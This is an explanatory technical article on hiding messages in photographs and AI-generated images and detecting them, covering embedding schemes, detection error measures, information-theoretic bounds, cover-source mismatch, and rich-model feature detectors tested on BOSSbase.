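# Steganalysis of AI-generated images and the cover-source mismatch problem

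## How messages are hidden in images and how detectors are judged

Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file so that onlookers don't suspect the message exists. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. Most research on images concerns camera photographs, and a detector that works well on one collection of photographs often works badly on another. AI image generators now add a large supply of images that didn't come from cameras.

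The usual statement of the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners planning an escape. They can communicate only through letters, which the warden reads and lets through if the content looks innocent. An encrypted letter would end the correspondence, so the prisoners (Alice and Bob, in later tellings) have to hide the fact that they are exchanging secrets. In image steganography, an image such as a holiday photograph takes the place of the letter. An image that carries no hidden message is a cover, an image that carries one is a stego image, and the warden's tool for telling them apart is a steganalyzer. Simmons's warden could also forge letters, but in steganalysis the warden usually only inspects the images, and succeeds by detecting that a message exists, without having to read it.

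Academic work assumes that this warden knows the hiding method and owns large, representative sets of images. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which security has to rest on a secret key alone. The survey *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) points out that real senders and wardens know very little about each other.

A human reviewer makes a poor warden because the changes that hide a message are usually too small to see. An 8-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and hiding schemes typically change a pixel by 1. Cernatič, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Perception in Two-Dimensional Mapping Techniques*, use a standard model of the smallest grey-level difference that people notice: about 3 levels against mid-grey, 6 against white and 20 against black. Uneven backgrounds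 make the eye even less sensitive (Zhou and Tian, 2025, *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*). The eye pools neighbouring pixels, so a person may notice a whole disc that is slightly too bright. But hiding schemes scatter their changes, with roughly as many increases as decreases, so the average brightness of any patch hardly changes. The reviewer also has no original image to compare with.

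### Changing the pixels

The simplest scheme is least-significant-bit embedding. Written in binary, every pixel value ends in a 0 if it is even and a 1 if it is odd. Alice makes these last bits spell the message. Here she hides the bits 1, 1, 0, 0 in four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover value | 142 | 87 | 200 | 53 |
| Its last bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
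| Message bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stego value | 143 | 87 | 200 | 52 |

Bob reads the message from the last bit of each pixel. About half the pixels already have the right last bit, so they don't change. The payload, or amount of hidden data, is 1 bit per pixel (bpp) here, which is 32 kilobytes in an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

The scheme leaves a statistical mark because it only raises even values and only lowers odd ones, so the numbers of 142s and 143s in an image, for example, move closer together. A variant called LSB matching avoids this by adding or subtracting 1 at random whenever a pixel's last bit needs to change. A serious weakness is that it still changes pixels in a clear sky as readily as pixels in a gravel path. In the sky, a pixel's neighbours predict its value almost exactly, so the residual (the pixel's value minus the prediction) is close to zero and a change of 1 stands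 out. In the gravel, the residuals are already large and erratic, so the same change is harder to detect.

Content-adaptive embedding exploits this difference. Alice first gives every pixel a cost, an estimate of how much a change there would help a detector, and then hides the message in whatever way keeps the total cost low. The changes end up in texture and noise. Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, describe a scheme of this kind called S-UNIWARD, which later researchers often use as a test case. It runs three filters over the cover, which respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Write $W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)$ for the response of filter $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in the cover $X$, and $Y$ for the stego image. The distortion is then

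$$D(X,Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{u,v}\frac{|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)-W^{(k)}_{uv}(Y)|}{\sigma+|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)|}$$

where $\sigma$ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The cost of a pixel is the value of $D$ when that pixel alone changes by 1.

Suppose $\sigma=1$ and a change moves some filter response by 0.5. Where the cover's response is 20, this adds $0.5/21\approx 0.024$ to the cost. Where the response is 0, it adds 0.5, about twenty times as much. The cost is summed over three directions, so a pixel has a high cost if the image is smooth in even one of them. A clean straight edge is smooth along its length, so S-UNIWARD mostly makes its changes elsewhere.

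Bob does not have the cover and cannot know which pixels Alice chose, so they use a code that lets him read the message without knowing. Suppose he reads two message bits from the first three pixels above, whose last bits are 0, 1, 0. The first message bit is 0 if pixels 1 and 2 have equal last bits and 1 if they differ, and the second compares pixels 2 and 3 in the same way. Bob would currently read 1, 1. If Alice wants to send 0, 1, she can change the last bit of pixel 1, or those of both pixels 2 and 3. Changing pixel 1, in the sky, adds a distortion of 10, while changing pixels 2 and 3, in gravel, adds only 1 each, so she changes those two. Syndrome-trellis codes, from Tomas Filler's dissertation, do this for whole images and come close to the lowest possible total distortion.

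### JPEG images

Many images circulate as JPEG files, which store coefficients instead of pixel values. The JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which converts each block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. One of them (the DC coefficient) gives the block's average brightness, and the other 63 (the AC coefficients) give the strength of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a number called its quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37.4 becomes 4, and the decoder later restores it as 40. JPEG loses information through this rounding, which is called quantisation. The quality factor, a setting that goes up to 100, determines the steps, and a higher factor gives smaller steps and a more faithful picture. Many fine-pattern coefficients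 round to zero, so researchers state JPEG payloads in bits per nonzero AC coefficient (bpnzAC).

JPEG schemes change the rounded coefficients. Turning the 4 above into a 5 strengthens one wave pattern across all 64 pixels of its block. J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD, therefore decompresses the image and computes $D$ on the resulting pixels, so that $D$ reflects how changing a coefficient affects the visible texture.

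J-MiPOD, which Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas presented in *Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability* (2020), starts from a statistical model instead. It treats the coefficients as independent Gaussian variables and places the changes to minimise the accuracy of the most powerful test, which is the best possible detector if the model is true. Real images do not follow the model exactly, and Holub and colleagues had already warned that a scheme tuned to an incomplete model of covers can end up easier to detect by a warden who examines features the model leaves out.

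### Counting a detector's mistakes

A steganalyzer gives each image a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Neural networks usually produce two numbers that sum to one, which researchers call the probabilities of cover and stego, imprecisely, as Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, remarks. The false-alarm rate $P_{FA}$ is the share of covers that the detector labels stego. The missed-detection rate $P_{MD}$ is the share of stego images that it labels covers. Lowering the threshold trades misses for false alarms. Suppose a detector produces these results on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images:

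| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | $P_{FA}$ | $P_{MD}$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 250 | 90 | 25% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 200 | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 340 | 4% | 34% | 19% |

The total error, $P_E=\min\tfrac12(P_{FA}+P_{MD})$, is the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates at the threshold where that average is lowest. It is 16% if these three thresholds are the only candidates, compared with 50% for random guessing.

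This measure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, as if half of all images were stego images. At the threshold of 0.5, a warden who screens a million images, 100 of which carry messages, would find 80 of those 100 and raise 119,988 false alarms. A detector with a respectable total error can therefore be useless for screening, where the miss rate at a very low false-alarm rate matters more.

A total error also applies only to a particular combination of detector, scheme and payload. Holub and colleagues first gave S-UNIWARD a very small $\sigma$, around $2\times10^{-15}$, which caused odd stripes in the map of likely changes. At 0.4 bpp, a detector that targeted those stripes with only 63 measurements per image had a total error of about 2%. With $\sigma=1$, the stripes disappeared and the same detector's error rose to 45%. A general-purpose detector with 34,671 measurements had a total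 error of about 20% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the flaw.

A cover source is the whole process that produces cover images: the camera or generator, its settings and all later processing. Cover-source mismatch is a difference in distribution between the cover sources used to train a detector and those used to test it. The mismatch problem is the resulting loss of accuracy, which researchers measure in several ways, including regret.

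### Images from a generator

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, the design that many AI image generators use. In training, an autoencoder first learns to compress a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and to rebuild the picture from it. Then a second network learns to remove noise from latents. To make a new picture, the generator draws random numbers from a normal distribution (the latent noise), and the second network removes the noise over a series of steps, often 20 or 50, usually guided by a text prompt. The decoder, the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds pictures, then turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers and the finished colour image has 786,432. The latent leaves out detail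 too fine for people to notice, so the decoder has to supply the fine grain that in a photograph comes largely from the sensor. Newer systems vary these parts. The one in *Efficient Image Synthesis with Sphere Latent Encoder* (2026), for example, uses a transformer as its denoising network, but it also works on latents and uses a decoder to produce the pixels.

Alice can use such a generator in two different ways. In the first, she generates a picture, saves it, and then runs S-UNIWARD or J-UNIWARD on the file. The saved picture is the cover, and the stego image differs from it by the same small, scattered changes as in a photograph. A steganalyzer that examines residuals is still the right kind of tool, although the cover source is now a generator and the detector may not have been trained on its images.

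Alice can instead put the message into the generation itself, which researchers call generative steganography. Because the latent noise is random, the message can determine part of it. In a simple version, Alice encrypts the message so that its bits look random, draws the size of each latent number at random as usual, and uses the next bit to set the number's sign. The result looks like ordinary latent noise to anyone without the key, and proofs of security build on this property. The idea is older than diffusion models. *DTAMS* (2026), which proposes a scheme of this kind, cites a 2018 method that wrote secrets into the latent noise of an earlier type of generator.

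*Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme by Hu and colleagues that hides messages in Stable Diffusion images. Alice writes 16,384 message bits as an array of +1s and −1s, mixes the array with a secret matrix that she shares with Bob, and uses the result as the generator's latent noise. Bob runs the generator backwards on the image to estimate that noise, undoes the mixing and reads the bits from the signs. He gets fewer than 2% of them wrong on average. The payload is only about 0.06 bits per pixel, but the message is fairly robust to JPEG compression.

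Here, a different message gives different latent noise and therefore a picture with different content, so the stego image has no original to deviate from. S-UNIWARD, by contrast, alters only the noise in an existing picture. The same decoder produces the pixels of the stego image and of any other output, and detectors that work on the image do not catch Hu and colleagues' scheme. Levecque and colleagues therefore run the generator backwards, as Bob does but without the key, and test the statistics of the latent noise they recover. This test is unlikely to be much use against S-UNIWARD, because running the generator backwards is imprecise and the error would probably hide changes of one grey level.

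## What theory allows when the distribution of clean images is known or unknown

A steganalyzer can only succeed if stego images turn up with different probabilities from covers. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, built a measure of security on this fact. Let $P_C(x)$ be the probability that Alice sends the image $x$ when she has nothing to hide, and $P_S(x)$ the probability that she sends it when she is hiding messages. Cachin measured the gap between the two distributions with the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

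$$D_{KL}=\sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and the scheme is then perfectly secure. If, for example, 50% of covers and 56% of stego images have some property, and the two groups differ in no other way, the divergence is about 0.01 bits.

A detector reduces each image to a verdict, and no processing of the images can increase the divergence. The verdicts on covers and on stego images therefore diverge by at most $D_{KL}$ as well:

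$$P_{FA}\log_2\frac{P_{FA}}{1-P_{MD}}+(1-P_{FA})\log_2\frac{1-P_{FA}}{P_{MD}}\le D_{KL}$$

If the detector never raises a false alarm, the first term vanishes and the rest simplifies to $P_{MD}\ge 2^{-D_{KL}}$. With a divergence of 0.01 bits per image, $2^{-0.01}\approx 0.993$, so the detector misses at least 99.3% of stego images when it examines them one at a time. It can reach that limit only if the other 0.7% contain something that no cover contains.

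The divergences of independent images add up. If Alice hides messages in each of 100 independent images, the total is 1 bit and the bound falls to 50%. The table also gives the bound for a warden who accepts false alarms on 5% of innocent batches.

| Images judged together | Total divergence | Least share missed, no false alarms | Least share missed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 99.3% | 92% |
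| 100 | 1 bit | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.06% |

### The best detector and what it has to know

Cachin's bound doesn't provide a detector. If the warden knows both distributions, the best one is the likelihood-ratio test, which divides $P_S(x)$ by $P_C(x)$ and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has fewer misses. Suppose the warden can only see whether an image's residuals are weak, moderate or strong:

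| Residuals | Share of covers | Share of stego images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Moderate | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Strong | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Flagging only images with strong residuals gives 10% false alarms and 80% misses. Flagging those with moderate residuals too gives 30% false alarms and 50% misses. Suppose Alice's camera is noisier than the one the warden studied, and 40% of her clean images have weak residuals, 30% moderate and 30% strong. The second rule then flags 60% of her clean images, although the 30% rate is still correct for the camera the warden studied.

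Beneš and Böhme (2024), in *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, classify wardens by what they know. Cachin's warden knows the cover source and the hiding method, but not the particular cover. Most experimenters assume something close to this and also tell the warden the length of the message. A warden without covers from Alice's source has to train on other images and may suffer from cover-source mismatch.

At the other extreme, a warden who has the cover only needs to compare it with the suspect image. With least-significant-bit embedding, the comparison fails only if the cover's last bits already match the message. For a 20-bit message, the chance is about one in a million.

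### The square-root law

A larger image has more room for a message, but the payload that Alice can safely hide grows more slowly than the room. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out the simplest version of this square-root law. The cover has $n$ independent pixels, each of which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A payload of size $m$ affects each pixel independently with probability $m/n$, and an affected pixel is 1 with a different probability, $q$. As $n$ grows, there are two cases:

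- If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, some detector becomes almost perfectly accurate.
- If $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, every detector gets closer and closer to guessing.

The detector in the proof counts the 1s. For $p=0.5$, $q=0.6$ and a million pixels, the count in a cover averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A payload that affects 1,000 pixels raises the average by 100, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. One that affects 10,000 pixels raises it by 1,000, or two standard deviations. With 100 million pixels, the standard deviation is 5,000, so a shift of two standard deviations takes 100,000 affected pixels, which is ten times the payload for a hundred times the pixels. The second case follows from Cachin's bound, because the total divergence is roughly proportional to $m^2/n$.

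Under this law, the same payload in bits per pixel is riskier in a larger image. An image of 2048 by 2048 pixels has 16 times as many pixels as one of 512 by 512, but it can safely hold only 4 times the payload, or a quarter as many bits per pixel. Ker also applies the law to batches of images, where the safe total payload grows with the square root of the number of covers.

Independent pixels are a poor model of a picture. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to covers in which each pixel depends on the one before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) reports the same relationship in tests of three real hiding methods against detectors of the time.

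The secret key must also be long enough. If Alice may choose any pixels in any order, she and Bob need a key longer than the message just to agree on the locations. Ker showed that, in one model where the key selects the locations, the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload, or the square-root law fails in the warden's favour.

The square-root law applies to imperfect schemes, which change the distribution of the images. The capacity of a perfect scheme grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but to build one, Alice must know the cover source exactly or be able to sample from it freely. The usual proofs of the law assume that the warden has perfect knowledge of the cover source. Ker dropped this assumption in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) and derived a parallel law for a warden with imperfect knowledge.

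### Photographs and computed images

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) calls photographs empirical covers because they are measurements of the world. Their distribution can only be estimated from examples, and no number of examples can prove the estimate correct. Mallet and colleagues add that the accuracy of a warden's estimate depends on the number and kind of images Alice supplies.

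Alice has the same difficulty. Some schemes, such as OutGuess, make extra changes to the cover to restore statistics that detectors are known to examine. Böhme reports that detectors looking for traces of the restoration had defeated all of these schemes, and that some were easier to detect than simpler schemes. The pixels of a photograph depend on one another in more ways than anyone has listed, so repairing one statistic tends to disturb another.

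Artificial covers come from a distribution that somebody has defined, for example by writing a program that draws random numbers and computes a picture from them. The program is itself the model of the covers, so the model is certainly correct. In *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (2009), Böhme argued that theorists who leave out the empirical side of the prisoners' problem make the problem substantially easier.

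Böhme didn't expect artificial covers to matter in practice, for two reasons. First, symbols drawn independently from a fully specified distribution can be compressed into random bits, which look like encrypted text. If the warden tolerates such traffic, Alice can send encrypted messages openly instead. Second, exchanging artificial covers can look suspicious. A few mathematicians might plausibly exchange fractal images, but the warden would wonder why members of a political opposition had started doing so.

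The second reason is now much weaker. Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, point out that AI-generated images are now so common online that sending one is not in itself suspicious. The first reason is weaker too, since a warden may well let pictures through while blocking encrypted text. Unlike a camera, an image generator therefore gives Alice a plausible cover source that is a program she can sample at will.

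### Why a generator makes provable security possible

Being able to sample images is enough for Alice to hide messages securely, even if she can't calculate the probability of any image. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that secure hiding is possible if and only if Alice can draw samples from the distribution of innocent messages and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. The innocent messages must also vary enough to give Alice a choice.

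In their definition, the warden knows the distribution and the hiding method, and chooses the hidden messages. The scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell Alice's output from ordinary samples noticeably better than by guessing. One direction of the theorem is easy to see, because if Alice can send stego images that pass as innocent, she can hide a random message to produce an image that no efficient observer can tell from an innocent sample.

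The other approach is selection. A secret key can divide all possible images into two groups of about equal size, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Alice generates images until she gets one from the right group. She never alters an image, and her choice looks like an ordinary random draw to anyone without the key. Each additional bit in the same image doubles the expected number of draws, so twenty bits would take about a million. In principle, this works even with a commercial generator that accepts only a prompt.

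Alice must also sample from the right distribution given what she has already sent. Hopper and colleagues give the example of network packets, which are numbered consecutively. A sender who transmitted only odd-numbered packets would stand out, although each packet looks normal on its own. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* shows that too little knowledge of past states can have catastrophic results. An account that posted twenty unrelated landscapes as one day's holiday album would also stand out.

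Later schemes avoid the wasted draws. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) deals with generators whose output probabilities Alice can calculate. Suppose a generator produces output A half of the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Alice encrypts her message into random-looking bits. If she sends A for each 0, and B or C with equal probability for each 1, the three outputs keep their usual frequencies and Bob can read every bit. Such a pairing, which preserves the probabilities of both the bits and the outputs, is called a coupling. The coupling with the lowest joint entropy transmits the most information.

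A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler computes the picture from the latent noise and the prompt. If Alice turns encrypted bits into noise with exactly the usual normal distribution, everything computed from that noise looks as it usually does, including the picture, its JPEG version and the estimate of the noise that a warden gets by running the generator backwards. A good cipher prevents anyone from efficiently telling encrypted text from random bits, so no efficient detector can pick out the stego images. Otherwise, anyone could make pictures from a string of bits and run the detector on them to learn whether the string was encrypted text or random.

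Bauer and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a scheme that works with Stable Diffusion. They assume the warden knows the model, its settings and the prompts, but not the key or Alice's random draws. An earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues produced realistic pictures but distorted the latent noise. Bauer and colleagues detect its images almost every time by running the generator backwards, so good picture quality is not evidence of security.

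Their proof doesn't cover a warden who studies the subjects of Alice's posts or her behaviour. Nor does it cover one with unlimited computing power, who could try every key of the cipher it relies on. It also compares Alice's images with outputs generated from truly random noise, which ordinary users' images may not be. If a popular program derives all its latent noise from a 32-bit seed, it can produce only about 4.3 billion noise arrays, and Alice's will almost certainly not be among them. A warden who could estimate the noise well enough might try every seed and find that none fits. Böhme had noticed a similar risk with creative software. Its random numbers are often predictable, so unusually good randomness could itself suggest steganography.

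### Which outputs count as ordinary

Beneš and Böhme distinguish detecting generative steganography from the usual task of detecting changes to a natural image. With generative steganography, the warden must decide which of two sources of randomness produced a synthetic image. This requires knowing what the generator produces when no message is hidden.

A model file alone doesn't determine this. Write $t$ for the prompt, $w$ for the model's weights, $s$ for the sampler and its settings, $d$ for the decoder and $e$ for the file encoding. The distribution of ordinary outputs is then

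$$P_C(x)=\sum_t \pi(t)\,P(x\mid t,w,s,d,e)$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the share of users' requests that use prompt $t$. Each part can vary. Users fine-tune the weights of open models, change the number of denoising steps, replace the decoder and save the result as PNG or as JPEG at various quality factors. The company behind a closed model can change any of these parts without notice, and only the company sees the prompts. A website may then resize the picture and compress it again.

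An observer who knows only that an image came from "Stable Diffusion" doesn't know its cover source. In Böhme's terms, the output is artificial for someone who controls the whole process and partly empirical for everybody else, who must estimate the missing parts from examples. Even someone who knows every part can't normally calculate $P_C(x)$ for a finished picture, because that would mean summing over every prompt and every latent noise sample that could have produced it. But with the right settings, they can generate as many clean samples as they need to train a detector or set its threshold.

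With the wrong settings, the error can easily exceed the signal from embedding. Suppose embedding causes a divergence of 0.01 bits per image and a different decoder causes 1 bit. A test that flags any departure from the reference will then mostly detect the difference in decoder. Mallet and colleagues similarly report that, in photographs, embedding often shifts the statistics much less than a change of cover source does.

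If Alice instead edits the pixels of a finished picture, full knowledge of the generator helps the warden far more. Unlike a camera, a deterministic generator will produce the same picture again from the same prompt, noise and settings. A warden who obtains all of these can recreate the cover and compare it with Alice's file. Some programs write the prompt and seed into the image file, so Alice would at least have to remove them.

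Watermarks complicate the reference further. Many providers mark their outputs so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Google has added an invisible watermark, SynthID, to its generators' images since 2023. The sampling script released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 also adds an invisible mark, but users can delete that step, so ordinary outputs of the same model exist with and without it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of image generators to mark outputs in a machine-readable format, originally from August 2026. Providers can put this mark in the file's metadata, which doesn't affect the pixels, or in the image itself.

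A watermarked picture carries a hidden signal even if its user has hidden nothing in it, so the warden has to treat pictures with the provider's usual mark as covers and look for anything beyond it. Bauer and colleagues describe two watermarking methods that work in the latent noise. Tree-Ring adds a pattern to the noise that influences the output, so a test that expects purely random noise could flag every marked picture. Gaussian Shading is designed to keep the noise normally distributed, so a single picture should pass that test. But if the provider used the same mark and key every time, the repeated pattern could still show up across a batch.

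A watermark could also help the warden. Böhme describes a trick in which the warden sells Alice a modified scanner that puts two marks in every image, one that survives embedding and one that embedding destroys. An image with only the first mark has been altered. If the warden knows that the images come from a particular generator, the second mark is enough. But that mark would also disappear when a website recompresses the image, and it would survive if Alice only selected among finished outputs without changing any.

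## Matched laboratory tests of detectors built on hand-designed noise features

A warden who doesn't know the exact distribution of photographs can't run the likelihood-ratio test and has to learn from examples. From about 2010 until neural networks took over, most researchers computed a long list of hand-designed measurements, or features, from the noise in each image, then trained a classifier to separate covers from stego images by their features. They mostly tested the classifier on matched data, with training and test images from the same collection.

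Feature lists grew because hiding schemes improved. SPAM, a feature set published in 2010, has 686 features. HUGO, an embedding scheme from the same year, minimises its distortion in a feature space of about ten million dimensions. Kodovský and Fridrich (2011), in *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, concluded that steganalysis also had to capture more statistics. Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, introduced the spatial rich model (SRM), which has 34,671 features. "Spatial" means that it works on pixel values, not JPEG coefficients.

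### From a row of pixels to 34,671 features

SRM first removes most of the picture's content by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and keeping only the residual. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, count 45 predictors. The simplest uses the pixel to the right, another averages the pixels to the left and right, and larger ones fit a whole block of neighbours. Different predictors work well in different places. On a smooth ramp with the values 100, 102, 104, the right-hand neighbour is off by 2 but the average of both neighbours is exactly right, so a change of 1 stands out more clearly in the average's residual.

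Besides these linear predictors, SRM has nonlinear ones that take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals at the same pixel. For example, if the horizontal residual is 3 and the vertical one is −1, the minimum is −1 and the maximum is 3. These values depend on how the image varies in several directions, which no single linear filter can measure.

Residuals can take many values, and most combinations of large values are too rare to count reliably. SRM therefore rounds and truncates them:

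$$r_{ij}=\mathrm{trunc}_T\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{z_{ij}}{q}\right)\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the residual at row $i$ and column $j$, $q$ is the quantisation step, and $\mathrm{trunc}_T$ replaces anything above $T$ with $T$ and anything below $-T$ with $-T$. With $T=2$, only the five values from −2 to 2 remain.

Take five neighbouring pixels with the values 142, 143, 141, 141 and 145, the right-hand neighbour as the predictor, and $q=1$. SRM computes the prediction minus the pixel, which only reverses the sign of the residual:

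| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 142 | 143 | 141 | 141 |
| Prediction | 143 | 141 | 141 | 145 |
| Residual | 1 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| After truncation | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The last row is one group of four neighbouring residuals, and SRM adds 1 to the entry for (1, −2, 0, 2) in a table of counts called a co-occurrence matrix. It then moves one pixel to the right and repeats this. The matrix has $5^4=625$ entries, and a 512 by 512 pixel greyscale image contributes about 260,000 groups to it.

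Suppose Alice raises the third pixel from 141 to 142. The four residuals become 1, −1, −1 and 4, so the group moves to the entry for (1, −1, −1, 2). The changed pixel affects two residuals, which belong to five overlapping groups, so one change can move up to five counts in this table alone.

Counting groups of four residuals is more informative than counting single residuals. In a perfectly flat patch, every group is (0, 0, 0, 0). If Alice raises one pixel by 1, a group of (0, 1, −1, 0) appears. Residuals of 1 and −1 are common in clean photographs too, but embedding makes this sequence more frequent. In heavy texture, a change replaces one unusual group with another, and each provides very weak evidence.

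The counts are more stable if the detector merges entries that should be about equally common. A mirror image or photographic negative of a scene has much the same noise as the original, so SRM adds together the counts for (1, −2, 0, 2), its reverse (2, 0, −2, 1), and the versions of both with the signs flipped. According to *Image forgery detection based on the fusion of machine learning and block-matching* (2013), this step, called symmetrisation, cuts the 625 entries to 169 for a linear filter and leaves 325 for a nonlinear one. The nonlinear number is higher because flipping the signs turns a minimum into a maximum, so SRM merges the tables for both, which together start with 1,250 entries.

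SRM repeats all this with different predictors and quantisation steps. A step of 1 puts residuals of 2 and 4 in the same class, while a step of 2 separates them, which helps in texture. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a software collection from Fridrich's group at Binghamton University, lists 106 submodels. Of these, 17 are linear and have two tables each, one counted along the direction of the prediction and one across it. The other 89 are nonlinear and have one table each. The total is

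$$17\times(2\times169)+89\times325=34{,}671.$$

A later version, maxSRM, takes into account that content-adaptive schemes are more likely to change some pixels than others. The warden knows the scheme and can estimate from the suspect image how likely Alice was to change each pixel. For each group, maxSRM adds the largest of the four change probabilities instead of 1. A group from a clear sky might then add 0.001 and one from gravel 0.3, so the sky no longer outweighs the places where Alice probably hid her message.

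### The ensemble classifier

No single entry in these tables gives Alice away. A classifier has to combine many slight shifts, and a simple way to do so is Fisher's linear discriminant. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights are

$$w=(\Sigma_c+\Sigma_s)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average features of the training covers and stego images, and the matrices $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_s$ describe how the features vary together within each class.

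The inverse matrix matters a great deal because it lets the discriminant use correlations between features. Suppose features A and B both range from 0 to 100 depending on the image's texture, and are always nearly equal in covers. Embedding raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged. Neither feature is much use by itself, because texture changes it far more than embedding does. But A − B is about 0 in covers and about 1 in stego images, and the discriminant will use this difference to separate them.

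With 34,671 features, the matrix has about 601 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 training images. Kodovský, Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub solved this in 2012 with the ensemble classifier, which trains many discriminants, each on a random subset of the features and a random sample of the training images. For a subset of 1,000 features, the matrix has only about half a million distinct entries. The discriminants classify each image as cover or stego by majority vote. Individual discriminants are often wrong, but they use different features and don't all make the same mistakes. Kodovský and Fridrich's earlier version typically used 30 to 150 discriminants with 300 to 3,000 features each.

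The ensemble classifier became popular mainly because it trained much faster on large feature sets than the support vector machine, the usual classifier at the time. DDE Lab found the ensemble about as accurate as a linear support vector machine, or slightly more accurate, and sometimes slightly less accurate than the slower nonlinear kind. Chaumont and Kouider (2012), in *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers with Boosting by Regression, and Post-Selection of Features*, tried weighting the ensemble's discriminants by regression instead of giving them equal votes.

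*Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* showed that one well-regularised linear classifier could do as well as an ensemble. Regularisation keeps the weights from relying on poorly estimated parts of the matrix. Most researchers had assumed that the ensemble's vote helped because it could draw a curved boundary between covers and stego images. Since a linear classifier did equally well, the accuracy came mostly from the features and careful estimation, and a single weighted sum is a fair model of how these detectors work.

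### Features for JPEG images

SRM's small filters don't account for the 8 by 8 blocks of a JPEG image, but the effect of a changed coefficient on a filtered pixel depends on where the pixel lies in its block. Two later feature sets therefore decompress the image, filter it, and count the residuals separately for different positions in the block. They count single residuals, while SRM counts groups of four.

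DCTR, by Holub and Fridrich, filters the image with the 64 wave patterns of the JPEG transform, applied at every pixel rather than once per block. Symmetry reduces the 64 positions in a block to 25 groups, and the quantised residuals fall into five classes by size, giving $64\times25\times5=8{,}000$ features. GFR, proposed by Song, Liu and colleagues in 2015, uses Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. These filters cover more directions than the JPEG patterns, which suits the irregular textures where schemes such as J-UNIWARD make their changes. GFR has 17,000 features, so it takes more computation.

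### Results on BOSSbase

The standard test set for this work was BOSSbase, which the organisers of the 2010 BOSS contest released. Version 1.01 has 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels from a few cameras. The organisers made the images from raw camera files, which they shrank and cropped.

In a typical test, the researcher embeds a random message of fixed relative length in each of 10,000 images, which gives 10,000 pairs of a cover and its stego version. Qin, Li and Huang, for example, trained on 5,000 pairs, tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. Keeping both images of a pair on the same side of the split ensures that both classes contain the same scenes, so the difference between their average features comes from the embedding alone.

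Fridrich and Kodovský tested SRM in matched conditions on three embedding methods: HUGO, an edge-adaptive scheme by Luo and colleagues, and a three-valued form of LSB matching. Accuracy levelled off as they added submodels, so adding more features of the same kind would probably have helped little. Holub and colleagues tested a general-purpose detector, the full SRM with the ensemble classifier, against S-UNIWARD on BOSSbase. Its error was about 20%, even though the hidden message was large, at 0.4 bpp or about 13 kilobytes per image.

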